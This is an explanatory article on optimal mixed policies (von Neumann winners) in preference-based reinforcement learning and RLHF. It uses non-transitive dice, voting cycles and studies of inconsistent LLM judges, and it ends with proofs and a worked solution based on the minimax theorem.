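# Optimal mixed policies in preference-based reinforcement learning and the minimax theorem

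## Comparing policies when there is no reward

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and the best policy, or way of acting, is the one with the highest expected total reward. A comparison gives the agent less information, because it shows only which of the two behaviours was better. Comparisons can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and then every fixed policy may lose to some other. If there are finitely many policies, some way of choosing among them at random does not lose on average to any of them. This is called an optimal mixed policy, and the proof that one exists uses the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1928.

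Rewards are sometimes hard to specify in practice. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) gives the example of medicine, where it may be impossible to put a patient's well-being and death on one numerical scale. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues) describes a driver in a race against the clock. Driving faster saves time but raises the chance of running off the track and dropping out. It is easy to state that finishing is better than dropping out and that finishing sooner is better than finishing later. A designer who wants rewards must also pick a penalty for dropping out, and different penalties lead to very different driving.

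Developers also fine-tune language models on comparisons, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) treats this term as equivalent to preference-based reinforcement learning. The usual RLHF procedure fits a reward function to the comparisons and then maximises it, whereas the definition of an optimal mixed policy uses the comparisons directly.

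### A decision process without rewards

The standard model of a task with several steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a starting state, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model normally also includes a reward function, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) notes that there is then always an optimal policy that does not choose actions at random. Without a reward function, such a policy is not guaranteed to exist.

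A small example from Gilbert and colleagues has three biased dice:

- Die A shows 4 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6.
- Die B shows 3 with probability 5/6 and 6 with probability 1/6.
- Die C shows 2 or 5, each with probability 1/2.

A player wants to roll a higher number than an opponent who has the same three dice, A, B and C. In the starting state, the player either throws A or declines it. Declining leads to a second state, where the player throws B or C. The episode ends after the throw, in one of six final states, one for each number. If the reward were the number rolled, every policy would have the same expected reward, because all three dice average exactly 3.5. Yet one die can be more likely than another to roll the higher number.

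A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as "start, decline A, second state, throw C, roll a 5". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it gives each trajectory a probability.

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation. The dice game has three that differ in practice, one for each die. (Strictly there are four, because a policy that always throws A can specify either of two actions for the second state, which it never reaches.) The number of deterministic policies is finite but grows quickly with the number of states. A task with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4 to the power of 20, about a trillion, even if the policies ignore the time step and the past.

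An action-randomised policy draws each action at random at the moment of acting. For example, a player might throw A with probability 3/13 and, if they don't, throw B with probability 3/10 or C with probability 7/10. Such a policy is memoryless if the probabilities depend only on the current state and time step, and history-dependent if they depend on everything so far in the episode.

A mixed policy is a probability distribution over whole policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. For example, the agent might pick "always A" with probability 3/13, "always B" with 3/13 and "always C" with 7/13. In this game, the action-randomised player just described throws each die as often as an agent using this mixed policy, though the two procedures are different.

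### From trajectories to policies

The preference margin M(τ, τ') between two trajectories is the probability that a rater prefers τ minus the probability that the rater prefers τ'. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If the rater always has a preference, a margin of 0.2 means that the rater prefers τ 60% of the time and τ' 40%. Preferences may vary because one rater wavers or because raters in a population disagree. In the dice game they don't vary, so the margin is 1 if the first trajectory ends in a higher number, −1 if it ends in a lower one, and 0 if the numbers are equal.

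Papers differ in what the rater compares. Swamy and colleagues use whole trajectories. Gilbert and colleagues use only the final state, but this is less restrictive than it sounds because the state can include a summary of the past, although this requires more states. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, compare single state-action pairs and weight each pair by how often a policy visits it in the long run. These weights form the policy's occupancy measure, which is meaningful even for a task that never ends. Colaço Carr and colleagues also subtract 1/2 from the probability of winning, so their margins have to be doubled to fit the scale from −1 to 1.

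To compare two policies π and π', let each produce a trajectory independently of the other, and take the average margin:

M(π, π') = E[M(τ, τ')] = Σ p(τ) p'(τ') M(τ, τ')

The sum runs over all pairs of trajectories, p(τ) is the probability that π produces τ, and p'(τ') is the probability that π' produces τ'. For die A against die B there are four pairs of numbers. A wins only when it shows 4 and B shows 3, which has probability 25/36. B wins in the other three cases, with probability 11/36 in total. The margin is 14/36, or about 0.39. The same calculation for every pair gives this table, in which each entry is the margin of the row against the column:

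| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 14/36 | −6/36 |
| **B** | −14/36 | 0 | 6/36 |
| **C** | 6/36 | −6/36 | 0 |

Ties between different trajectories are common in larger problems. Gilbert (2017), in *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria*, computed policies for a model of the Spanish version of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* One policy maximised expected winnings. Another was optimal under pairwise comparison, which considers only which policy wins more money. The second policy won more than the first 44% of the time and at least as much 75% of the time. It therefore lost 25% of the time, so its margin was 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19, even though its average winnings were lower.

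The margin between policies has two properties that the later theory depends on. The first is skew-symmetry: M(π', π) = −M(π, π'). Swapping the policies swaps the trajectories in every term of the sum, which changes each term's sign. When π' = π, the margin equals its own negative, so it is zero and every policy ties with itself on average. Individual comparisons can still have a winner: two throws of die A differ in 10 of 36 cases, and each throw wins five of those.

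The margin is also linear in the mixing weights. Let a mixed policy μ draw policy π₁ with probability α₁, π₂ with probability α₂ and so on. The probability that μ produces some trajectory is the weighted average of the probabilities under π₁, π₂ and the rest. Putting this average into the sum gives

M(μ, π') = α₁M(π₁, π') + α₂M(π₂, π') + …

The same holds for the opponent: if ν draws πⱼ with probability βⱼ, then M(μ, ν) is the sum of αᵢβⱼM(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all i and j. The table of margins between single policies therefore determines the margin between any two mixtures of them. For example, a player who picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 has a margin against C of 2/3 × (−6/36) + 1/3 × 6/36 = −1/18. The margin does not depend this simply on the probabilities of single actions, because those probabilities multiply across successive steps.

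Mathematicians call a function with both properties skew-symmetric and bilinear (linear in each of its two arguments). According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced utility functions of this form in 1982. They include ordinary rewards as a special case, in which the margin is the reward of the first item minus the reward of the second, on whatever scale the rewards have. But some of these functions are not differences of rewards. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a margin can be a difference of rewards only if the margin of x over z always equals the margin of x over y plus the margin of y over z. The dice margins violate this condition: A's margin over B plus B's margin over C is 20/36, while A's margin over C is −6/36.

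### What "optimal" can mean

When there is no score to maximize, a natural definition of an optimal policy is one that beats or ties every other policy. This definition has a stricter and a looser version.

A stricter requirement is that there be a Condorcet winner, a single policy that beats every other policy in pairwise comparison. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied the same problem in elections in the 18th century. The dice game has no Condorcet winner because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

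A von Neumann winner is a mixed policy whose expected margin against every policy is at least zero. In the dice game, it is the mixture with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. Its margin against A is 3/13 × (−14/36) + 7/13 × 6/36 = 0, and its margins against B and C are also zero. Checking the single policies is enough because, by linearity, the margin against a mixed opponent is a weighted average of the margins against single policies, so it is at least zero too.

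The von Neumann criterion is looser than the Condorcet criterion, but when a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only von Neumann winner. Any other mixture puts some weight on policies that lose to the Condorcet winner, and the rest on the Condorcet winner itself, which only ties. The mixture's margin against the Condorcet winner is therefore negative.

A von Neumann winner is optimal only in a modest sense. It can lose any particular comparison, and on average it may only tie even with a policy that loses badly to another policy. For example, die B loses to die A by 14/36, yet the optimal mixture only ties with B.

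Two further terms describe how far a policy is from this goal. A best response to a policy is a policy with the highest expected margin against it. The exploitability of a policy is the margin that a best response achieves:

exploitability of π = the largest value of M(π', π) over all policies π'

It cannot be negative, because an opponent can always copy π and tie. It is zero exactly when no policy has a positive margin against π, and by skew-symmetry that is the definition of a von Neumann winner. Some values for the dice game follow from the table of margins:

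| Policy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Always B | A | 7/18 ≈ 0.39 |
| Always C | B | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| A with 2/3, B with 1/3 | A | 7/54 ≈ 0.13 |
| Each die with 1/3 | A | 2/27 ≈ 0.07 |
| A 3/13, B 3/13, C 7/13 | any die | 0 |

Even a crude mixture has lower exploitability than the best single die. Gilbert and colleagues call exploitability the loss, and Colaço Carr and colleagues call it the optimality gap. It is useful for evaluating algorithms that only approximate an optimal policy. An exploitability of 0.1 means that no opponent can win more than 55% of comparisons, if ties count as half a win.

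Gilbert's thesis defines an optimal policy as one that minimizes exploitability. Gilbert then proves that such policies are exactly the ones that beat or tie every other policy. The proof requires the minimum exploitability to be zero, which is shown using the minimax theorem.

### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from voting theory and predates its use in reinforcement learning. In voting, the alternatives are candidates, and the margin between two candidates is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to the French mathematician Germain Kreweras, who in 1965 considered lotteries over candidates that no other lottery beats. Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, which shows who won but not by how much. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social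 Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at the idea independently and described a procedure that builds such a lottery from the ballots and uses it to pick the winner. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it.

The idea reached sequential decisions in 2015, when *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues) used Fishburn's utility functions to compare policies in Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps. In the same year, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" for a problem with only one step. A learner sees a context, such as a web user's query, chooses two actions, such as two rankings of search results, and observes which one wins. A policy is a rule that maps contexts to actions, and the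 margin between two policies is the average result when both respond to the same context. Weng's 2017 overview brought the two lines of work together and presented the idea as an alternative to assuming that cycles never occur or borrowing a stronger voting rule. In a footnote, Weng specifies that the randomisation is over policies, not actions.

Writers on voting call a von Neumann winner a "maximal lottery", and Swamy and colleagues call it a "minimax winner".

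## Testing whether one deterministic policy is best

A deterministic policy is optimal if no other policy beats it, so we can test for one by looking for a row with no negative entries in the table of margins. If every entry in that row except the zero on the diagonal is positive, the policy is a Condorcet winner. If the row has other zeros, the policy ties with those rivals, and more than one policy may be unbeaten. The table doesn't need columns for mixed policies, because the margin against a mixed policy is a weighted average of the margins against the deterministic policies in it.

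The dice game fails this test, because every die's row has a negative entry.

A search for a Condorcet winner can start by comparing two policies, discarding the loser, and comparing the remaining policy with the next one until only one is left. A Condorcet winner would win every comparison, so only this last policy can be one. The search then checks it against the policies it has not yet been compared with. For 100 policies, this takes at most 197 comparisons, while the full table has 4,950 distinct pairs.

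Most tasks have far too many policies even for this shortcut. One can still check a given candidate, because Gilbert and colleagues show that finding the best response to a fixed opponent is an ordinary reward problem. The reward for each final state is its expected margin against the opponent's final state. Suppose the candidate is die C, which shows 2 or 5 with equal probability. The rewards for rolling 1 to 6 are then −1, −1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 and 1. Die A has an expected reward of −1/6 and die B has 1/6, so B beats C and the candidate fails. If the highest expected reward had been zero, C would have passed. Finding a good candidate is harder, and a later section covers it.

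A cycle that leaves no policy unbeaten can come from one person's circular preferences, disagreement between people, or chance in the environment.

### Circular preferences in one person

A person can have circular preferences without choosing carelessly. Suppose someone compares three routes to work and always prefers the one that is better on at least two of three features, a rule that the mathematician Kenneth May studied in the 1950s. The routes rank as follows:

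| | Speed | Comfort | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| **Route B** | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| **Route C** | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A is better than B on speed and price, B is better than C on speed and comfort, and C is better than A on comfort and price. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of these margins is 1 because the person applies the rule the same way every time. A policy that always takes one route thus loses every comparison with the policy that always takes the route the person prefers to it.

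*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies a similar rule to published test results for language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The results include six measures, such as accuracy, running time and length of output. For each set of three measures, one model beats another if it is better on the majority of them, and near-ties do not count. Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects, including one among versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. A subject was counted if any of the 20 possible sets of three measures produced a cycle, which makes a high count easier to reach. Even so, the result shows that a sensible-looking rule for combining accuracy with measures such as running time often gives no consistent ranking.

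### Disagreement between consistent people

A group can have circular preferences even if each member has a consistent ranking. This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the standard example, in which three equal groups of raters rank three responses from a language model:

| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
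|---|---|
| 1/3 | A, B, C |
| 1/3 | B, C, A |
| 1/3 | C, A, B |

The first and third groups, two thirds of the raters, prefer A to B, so A's margin over B is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Likewise, B has a margin of 1/3 over C, and C has a margin of 1/3 over A. Every policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to another such policy.

The cycle can also occur when the groups differ in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works out the general case. Let the groups have shares a, b and c, in the order of the table. Only the second group prefers B to A, so the margin of A over B is 1 − 2b. Likewise, the margin of B over C is 1 − 2c, and the margin of C over A is 1 − 2a. All three margins are positive when each group is smaller than half the population. For example, shares of 40%, 35% and 25% give margins of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If one group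 has a majority, its favourite response beats both others and there is no cycle.

The same mechanism may explain some circular preferences in a single language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model choose between many pairs of items. If its choices sometimes follow one ordering and sometimes another, the pooled choices can form a cycle even though each ordering is consistent. The paper fits a statistical model that can recover the separate orderings from the pooled data. A cycle in the table of margins rules out the same policies whatever its cause, but the cause matters to a developer who could avoid the cycle by collecting separate data for each ordering.

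### Chance in the environment

Even if there is only one person, who ranks all outcomes consistently, cycles between policies are still possible when the outcomes depend on chance. The dice game has such a cycle, although the only preference is for higher numbers.

A's margin over B was 14/36. B beats C if it shows 6, which has probability 1/6, or if it shows 3 while C shows 2, which has probability 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12. B therefore wins with probability 7/12, or 21/36, and C wins with probability 15/36, so B's margin is 6/36. C beats A if it shows 5, which has probability 1/2, or if it shows 2 while A shows 1, which has probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The total is again 7/12, so C's margin over A is also 6/36. Each die therefore loses to one of the others.

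Researchers who assume a hidden reward meet the same problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, suppose that every trajectory has a reward and that the rater always prefers the trajectory with the higher one. They then construct a task in which three policies form a cycle:

| Policy | Reward of the trajectory | Expected reward |
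|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| π₁ | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| π₂ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

Policy π₁ beats π₀ in 80% of comparisons, because 0.02 is more than 0.01, and its margin is 0.6. Policy π₂ beats π₁ in 60% of comparisons, a margin of 0.2. Policy π₀ beats π₂ in 52%, because π₂ wins only when it earns 0.5 and π₀ earns 0.01, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The margin of π₀ over π₂ is thus 0.04. Every policy loses to another, including π₂, which has the highest expected reward. (The last margin would also be hard to detect. A rater would have to make about 2,500 comparisons before a margin of 0.04 stood two standard errors away from zero.)

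A consistent utility over trajectories is not enough here because a policy in a random environment produces a lottery over trajectories, and pairwise comparison ranks these lotteries by how often one policy's trajectory beats the other's. When π₁ beats π₀, it wins by only 0.01, but when it loses, it loses by 0.98. The margin gives every win and loss the same weight, while expected reward also depends on their size.

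Noise in the rater's answers does not necessarily remove the cycle. In the usual model of noisy comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one item is a smooth, S-shaped function of the difference in reward. If the rewards in this example were 1,000 times larger, the smallest relevant difference would be 10, and the rater would prefer the better trajectory with a probability above 99.99%. The margins would hardly change, so the cycle would remain. Bradley–Terry preferences do guarantee a Condorcet winner when each policy leads to one certain outcome, as when a language model gives a fixed response to a prompt, because the outcome with the highest reward beats every other.

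*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that comparisons may not contain enough information to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which one might otherwise choose despite the cycle. This happens if the rater always chooses the trajectory with the higher reward, or if the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities is unknown. For example, suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and a second policy always earns 0.01. The first has the higher expected reward. If the second always earned 0.5 instead, it would have the higher expected reward, but a rater who always picks the higher-reward trajectory would give the same answers in both cases.

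### When a deterministic optimum exists

The simplest sufficient condition for one deterministic policy to be best is that preferences over trajectories are consistent and nothing in the environment is random. Each deterministic policy then produces one trajectory, so ranking the trajectories also ranks the policies, and no other policy beats the one with the best trajectory.

With random transitions, a deterministic policy is still optimal if the margin between two trajectories is proportional to the difference in their rewards. Xu and colleagues prove this by taking averages. If M(τ, τ') = k(r(τ) − r(τ')) for some positive constant k, then M(π, π') is k times the difference in expected reward. A policy with the highest expected reward therefore has no negative entry in its row, and a standard result in reinforcement learning is that one such policy is deterministic. In the dice game, a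 margin proportional to the difference between the numbers would make all three dice tie.

Xu and colleagues base their algorithms on the weaker assumption that whenever one policy has a higher expected reward than another, its margin over the other is at least a fixed positive multiple of the difference in their expected rewards. If a single policy has the highest expected reward, this assumption makes it a Condorcet winner. The assumption does not hold in their own three-policy example, where π₂ has a higher expected reward than π₀ but loses to it.

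None of these conditions is necessary, because a cycle matters only if it involves the best policies. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, which has these margins:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| **Response 2** | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| **Response 3** | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| **Response 4** | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

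Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but response 4 beats all of them and is a Condorcet winner, so a cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, however, there must be a cycle, and Liu and colleagues prove that any set of responses with a cycle also contains a cycle of three.

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, fitting a reward function and maximising it may select a different response. Liu and colleagues consider five raters, of whom two rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3 and three rank them in the order 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three raters to two. But response 1 has the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8, because no rater puts it last. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward is therefore highest for response 1, and a model that fully maximises this reward always gives that response. To find a deterministic optimum, it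 is therefore safer to check the table of margins than to rely on a fitted reward.

#### Rankings of whole distributions

The examples so far compare trajectories in pairs. A designer could instead start from a complete and transitive ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories, which excludes cycles. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that there may still be no optimal policy, under a stricter definition of "optimal" that requires a policy to be best from the start and after every history that could occur.

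In the counterexample, an agent makes two choices between actions 0 and 1. The first signal is 0, and after each action a fair coin decides whether the next signal is 0 or 1. If every trajectory in a distribution begins with signal 0, action 0, signal 0, then more uses of action 1 are better; otherwise, fewer are better.

At the start, no policy can guarantee the special opening, because it depends on the coin, so the best plan is never to use action 1. Once the special opening has occurred, all remaining trajectories have it, and using action 1 becomes better. No policy is therefore best both at the start and after the special opening. The agent would later have a reason to abandon its plan. This failure differs from a cycle because "always take action 0" is still the best policy when judged only from the start.

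Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if a complete and transitive ranking of distributions also meets a condition they call consistency, some deterministic policy is optimal after every possible history. Consistency requires that if distribution Q is at least as good as P, then a mixture of Q with any third distribution R is at least as good as a mixture of P with R in the same proportions. They construct the policy by picking the best action for each history at the last decision, then moving back one step at a time. Consistency ensures that a better continuation after one result of a chance event never makes the whole distribution worse.

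These conditions can hold without a reward function. For example, a designer might rank policies by expected safety and use expected speed only to break exact ties. No single numerical reward can express this ranking if both criteria matter, because even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. The ranking is still complete, transitive and consistent, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

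Comparisons of dice violate consistency as well as transitivity. A beats B, but adding the same share of C to both sides can reverse the result. If one player throws A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, while the other throws B a quarter of the time and C otherwise, then by linearity the first player's margin is 1/16 × 14/36 + 3/16 × (−6/36 − 6/36) = −11/288. The margin is negative because C beats A but loses to B.

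### How often cycles occur

In theory, whether one deterministic policy is best depends strongly on the number of responses. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among these rankings, and about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. They also found that when at least three raters draw their rankings of n responses independently at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

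The probability of a Condorcet winner is more relevant to the test, and it tends to zero much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with n responses it falls like 1/√n for three raters, n^(−2/3) for five, and 1/n for any even number of raters. With three raters, a hundredfold increase in the number of responses makes a Condorcet winner only about ten times less likely.

These results can hold even when some responses are better than others. Liu and colleagues give each response a weight, and each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights must stay bounded as n grows. Suppose one response has 100 times the weight of every other. A given rival then has about a 1% chance of ranking above it for any one rater, and about a 0.03% chance of doing so for at least two raters out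 of three. Among 10,000 rivals, about three would be expected to beat it. The result is convincing if poor responses really have a small, independent chance of winning a majority, but less so if almost everyone recognises the best response and rejects the same bad ones.

In data from human raters, cycles are rarer than this theory might suggest, at least for small sets. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers in two groups of five. For each prompt, a designer compared all six pairs of four computer-generated images. There were nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. In the released data, no individual designer's judgements contain a circular triple. But the interface let designers continue until their ranking was settled, and the researchers converted each set of comparisons into a strict ranking, so the study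 may understate how circular first impressions are. The groups' majority preferences did contain cycles, but on every criterion the rate was no higher than the 21.1% expected from five random rankings. The cycles therefore came from disagreement between designers, and were fairly rare because the designers partly agreed.

Language models that act as judges are less consistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on two public collections of responses, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It measured how often a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. The 8-billion-parameter model did this in 10.8% of cases when it judged overall quality and in 8.5% when it judged how well a response followed instructions.

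How often preferences are non-transitive depends on both the judge and the items. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses from models of different strengths and found violations of transitivity in all four of its test scenarios. Violations generally became more frequent as the models came closer in quality, and close competitors are the ones that matter in a search for the best policy. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had higher rates, which stayed about the same however far apart the models were. The paper explains that a weak judge often cannot tell which response is better, so its choices mostly reflect biases. All these judges are now several generations old, and stronger models may well be more consistent.

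Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested language models on decisions about which homeless households should receive services and which emergency patients should be seen first. They used a measure that needs only the number of wins for each item. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins plays this role in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so the number of circular triples among n items is

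T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of T to its largest possible value. It is 1 if there are no circular triples and 0 if there are as many as possible. For the three dice, each with one win, T is 1 and the coefficient is 0.

In simulated data with a hidden score for each item, this coefficient rose as the number of items grew. In the real cases it levelled off, so the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. Llama had the highest consistency throughout, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one run to the next, and DeepSeek often fell between them. A judge can therefore produce few cycles in each run and still rank the items differently in the next. A table of margins should combine repeated runs, since a single run may show a winner that another would not.

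Pásztor and colleagues trained five reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and treated each model as a separate rater. For each prompt they compared a larger set of 20 responses, five from each of four language models. The majority preferences contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Each simulated rater ranks responses by a numerical score and so cannot have circular preferences, which means that all of these cycles came from disagreement between the five criteria. The cycles, almost 19 million in total, were spread very unevenly across prompts. A third of all prompts had between one and nine, and only 2.5% had a thousand or more.

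The 57% of prompts with cycles is an upper limit on the share with no deterministic optimum. Every prompt without a Condorcet winner must have a cycle, but some prompts with cycles will also have a response that beats the other 19. The share with no deterministic optimum could therefore be much smaller, and it cannot be calculated from the published cycle counts. Someone would have to check each table for an unbeaten row.

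## Why an optimal mixed policy must exist

Even when every deterministic policy loses to some other, some mixed policy beats or ties all of them. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the margin of their policy over the opponent's. The opponent's payoff is the negative of this margin, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs.

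The opponent exists only in the proof, and no second agent acts in the environment. A policy that no opponent could beat is one with no negative margins, so the imaginary opponent is a way to check all rival policies at once.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose one player in the dice game must announce a single die and the other then picks a best response. Going first is a disadvantage. A and C each lose to another die by 1/6, and B loses by more, so the best margin the first player can guarantee is −1/6, while the second player can always get at least 1/6.

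Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this disadvantage disappears if the players can announce mixtures. The player who goes second then knows the probabilities but not which policy the draw will select. For any game with finitely many options,

max_w min_u M(w, u) = min_u max_w M(w, u)

where w and u are mixed policies. On the left, the first player announces w, the opponent answers with the u that is worst for w, and the first player has chosen w with this in mind. On the right, the opponent announces u and the first player answers. The left side can't be larger than the right, because a player who goes second can always use the mixture they would have announced. The theorem adds that it can't be smaller either. The common number is called the value of the game.

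In a symmetric game the value is zero. Call the left side v. By skew-symmetry, M(w, u) = −M(u, w), so the right side is

min_u max_w [−M(u, w)] = −max_u min_w M(u, w) = −v

The theorem therefore gives v = −v, and v must be zero.

A mixture w that achieves the maximum on the left is called a maximin mixture. Its worst margin against any opponent is zero, so it beats or ties every policy and is a von Neumann winner. Conversely, every von Neumann winner is a maximin mixture, because an opponent can copy any mixture, so no mixture's worst margin exceeds zero. Dudík and colleagues state this equivalence as their first proposition and conclude that every table of margins has a von Neumann winner. The lowest possible exploitability is therefore zero, as Gilbert's definition of an optimal policy requires.

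If both players use the same von Neumann winner, neither can do better by switching to another policy. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium, and many papers on preference-based learning use this term for the goal. *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games* derives the game's zero value directly from this idea. If one player had a negative payoff at equilibrium, they could copy the opponent's mixture and tie, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

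### A proof for skew-symmetric margins

The general minimax theorem covers games in which the players have different options, but for a table of margins there is a short proof that does not need it.

Let π₁, …, πₙ be the deterministic policies. For each mixed policy w, list its margins against all of them:

g(w) = (M(w, π₁), …, M(w, πₙ))

The mixture w is a von Neumann winner exactly when no number in this list is negative. Each list is a point in n-dimensional space. In the dice game, each die's row of the margin table is a point in three-dimensional space, and the mixtures fill the triangle between the three points. In general, because margins are linear in the mixing weights, the points g(w) fill a convex set G, meaning that G contains the straight line between any two of its points. G is also compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its boundary.

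The points with no negative coordinates form another convex set, called the non-negative orthant. In three dimensions it is one eighth of space. A von Neumann winner exists exactly when G and the orthant share a point.

Suppose they have none. Then a flat boundary, or hyperplane, separates them, because one can always place a hyperplane strictly between a compact convex set and a closed convex set that do not meet. In symbols, there are numbers u₁, …, uₙ and c such that

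- Σ uⱼgⱼ < c for every point g in G, and
- Σ uⱼpⱼ > c for every point p in the orthant.

The origin is in the orthant and gives a sum of zero, so c is negative, and so is the sum for every point in G. No uⱼ can be negative, because a point in the orthant with a large enough jth coordinate and zeros elsewhere would then have a sum below c. The uⱼ also can't all be zero, since the sum would then be zero on G. Dividing each uⱼ by their total gives probabilities that define a mixed policy u.

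By linearity, Σ uⱼM(w, πⱼ) is the margin M(w, u). This margin is negative for every w, so every mixed policy, including u itself, loses to u. But M(u, u) is zero by skew-symmetry. This contradiction shows that G and the orthant must meet. In the dice game they meet only at the origin, where the margins against all three dice are zero.

The proof assumes a finite number of policies, linearity and skew-symmetry. It does not require preferences to be transitive or to come from a reward, and it allows ties.

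*Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games* gives another proof, based on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It maps each mixture s to the mixture x that maximises M(x, s) minus a small multiple of the squared distance between x and s. The penalty makes x unique and continuous in s. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point, so some s is its own maximiser. No policy beats this s, because if one did, a small step of size t from s towards it would gain an amount proportional to t and incur a penalty proportional to only t², so s would not be the maximiser. A similar argument works for games that are not zero-sum. Another proof uses repeated play; it is also a learning method and comes up in a later section.

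### Solving the dice game

These proofs show that an optimal mixture exists, but they do not give its weights. In the dice game, we can find the weights by choosing them so that each of the three dice ties with the mixture.

Ties are the right condition because a von Neumann winner w always ties with each policy in its mixture. The average of w's margins against each policy, weighted by w's own weights, is M(w, w), which is zero. None of these margins is negative, so every policy with a positive weight must have a margin of exactly zero.

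An optimal mixture must give all three dice positive weight. A mixture of only A and B loses to A, unless it is A alone, in which case it loses to C. The same reasoning rules out the other pairs. Liu and colleagues note that this is true of any cycle of three responses when there are no others to choose from.

Let the weights of A, B and C be a, b and c. In units of 1/36, the conditions are:

- against A: −14b + 6c = 0
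- against B: 14a − 6c = 0
- against C: −6a + 6b = 0

The last equation gives a = b, and either of the others gives c = 7a/3. Because the weights add up to 1, they must be 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. The table shows what each die contributes to the mixture's margin:

| Opponent | From A (3/13) | From B (3/13) | From C (7/13) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −42/468 | 42/468 | 0 |
| **B** | 42/468 | 0 | −42/468 | 0 |
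| **C** | −18/468 | 18/468 | 0 | 0 |

The same method solves any cycle of three. If A beats B by x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z, the weights are

A: y/(x + y + z), B: z/(x + y + z), C: x/(x + y + z)

Each policy's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Die C gets the largest weight because the contest between A and B is the most lopsided. If A beat B by a larger margin, A's weight would fall and C's would rise, which can be counterintuitive.

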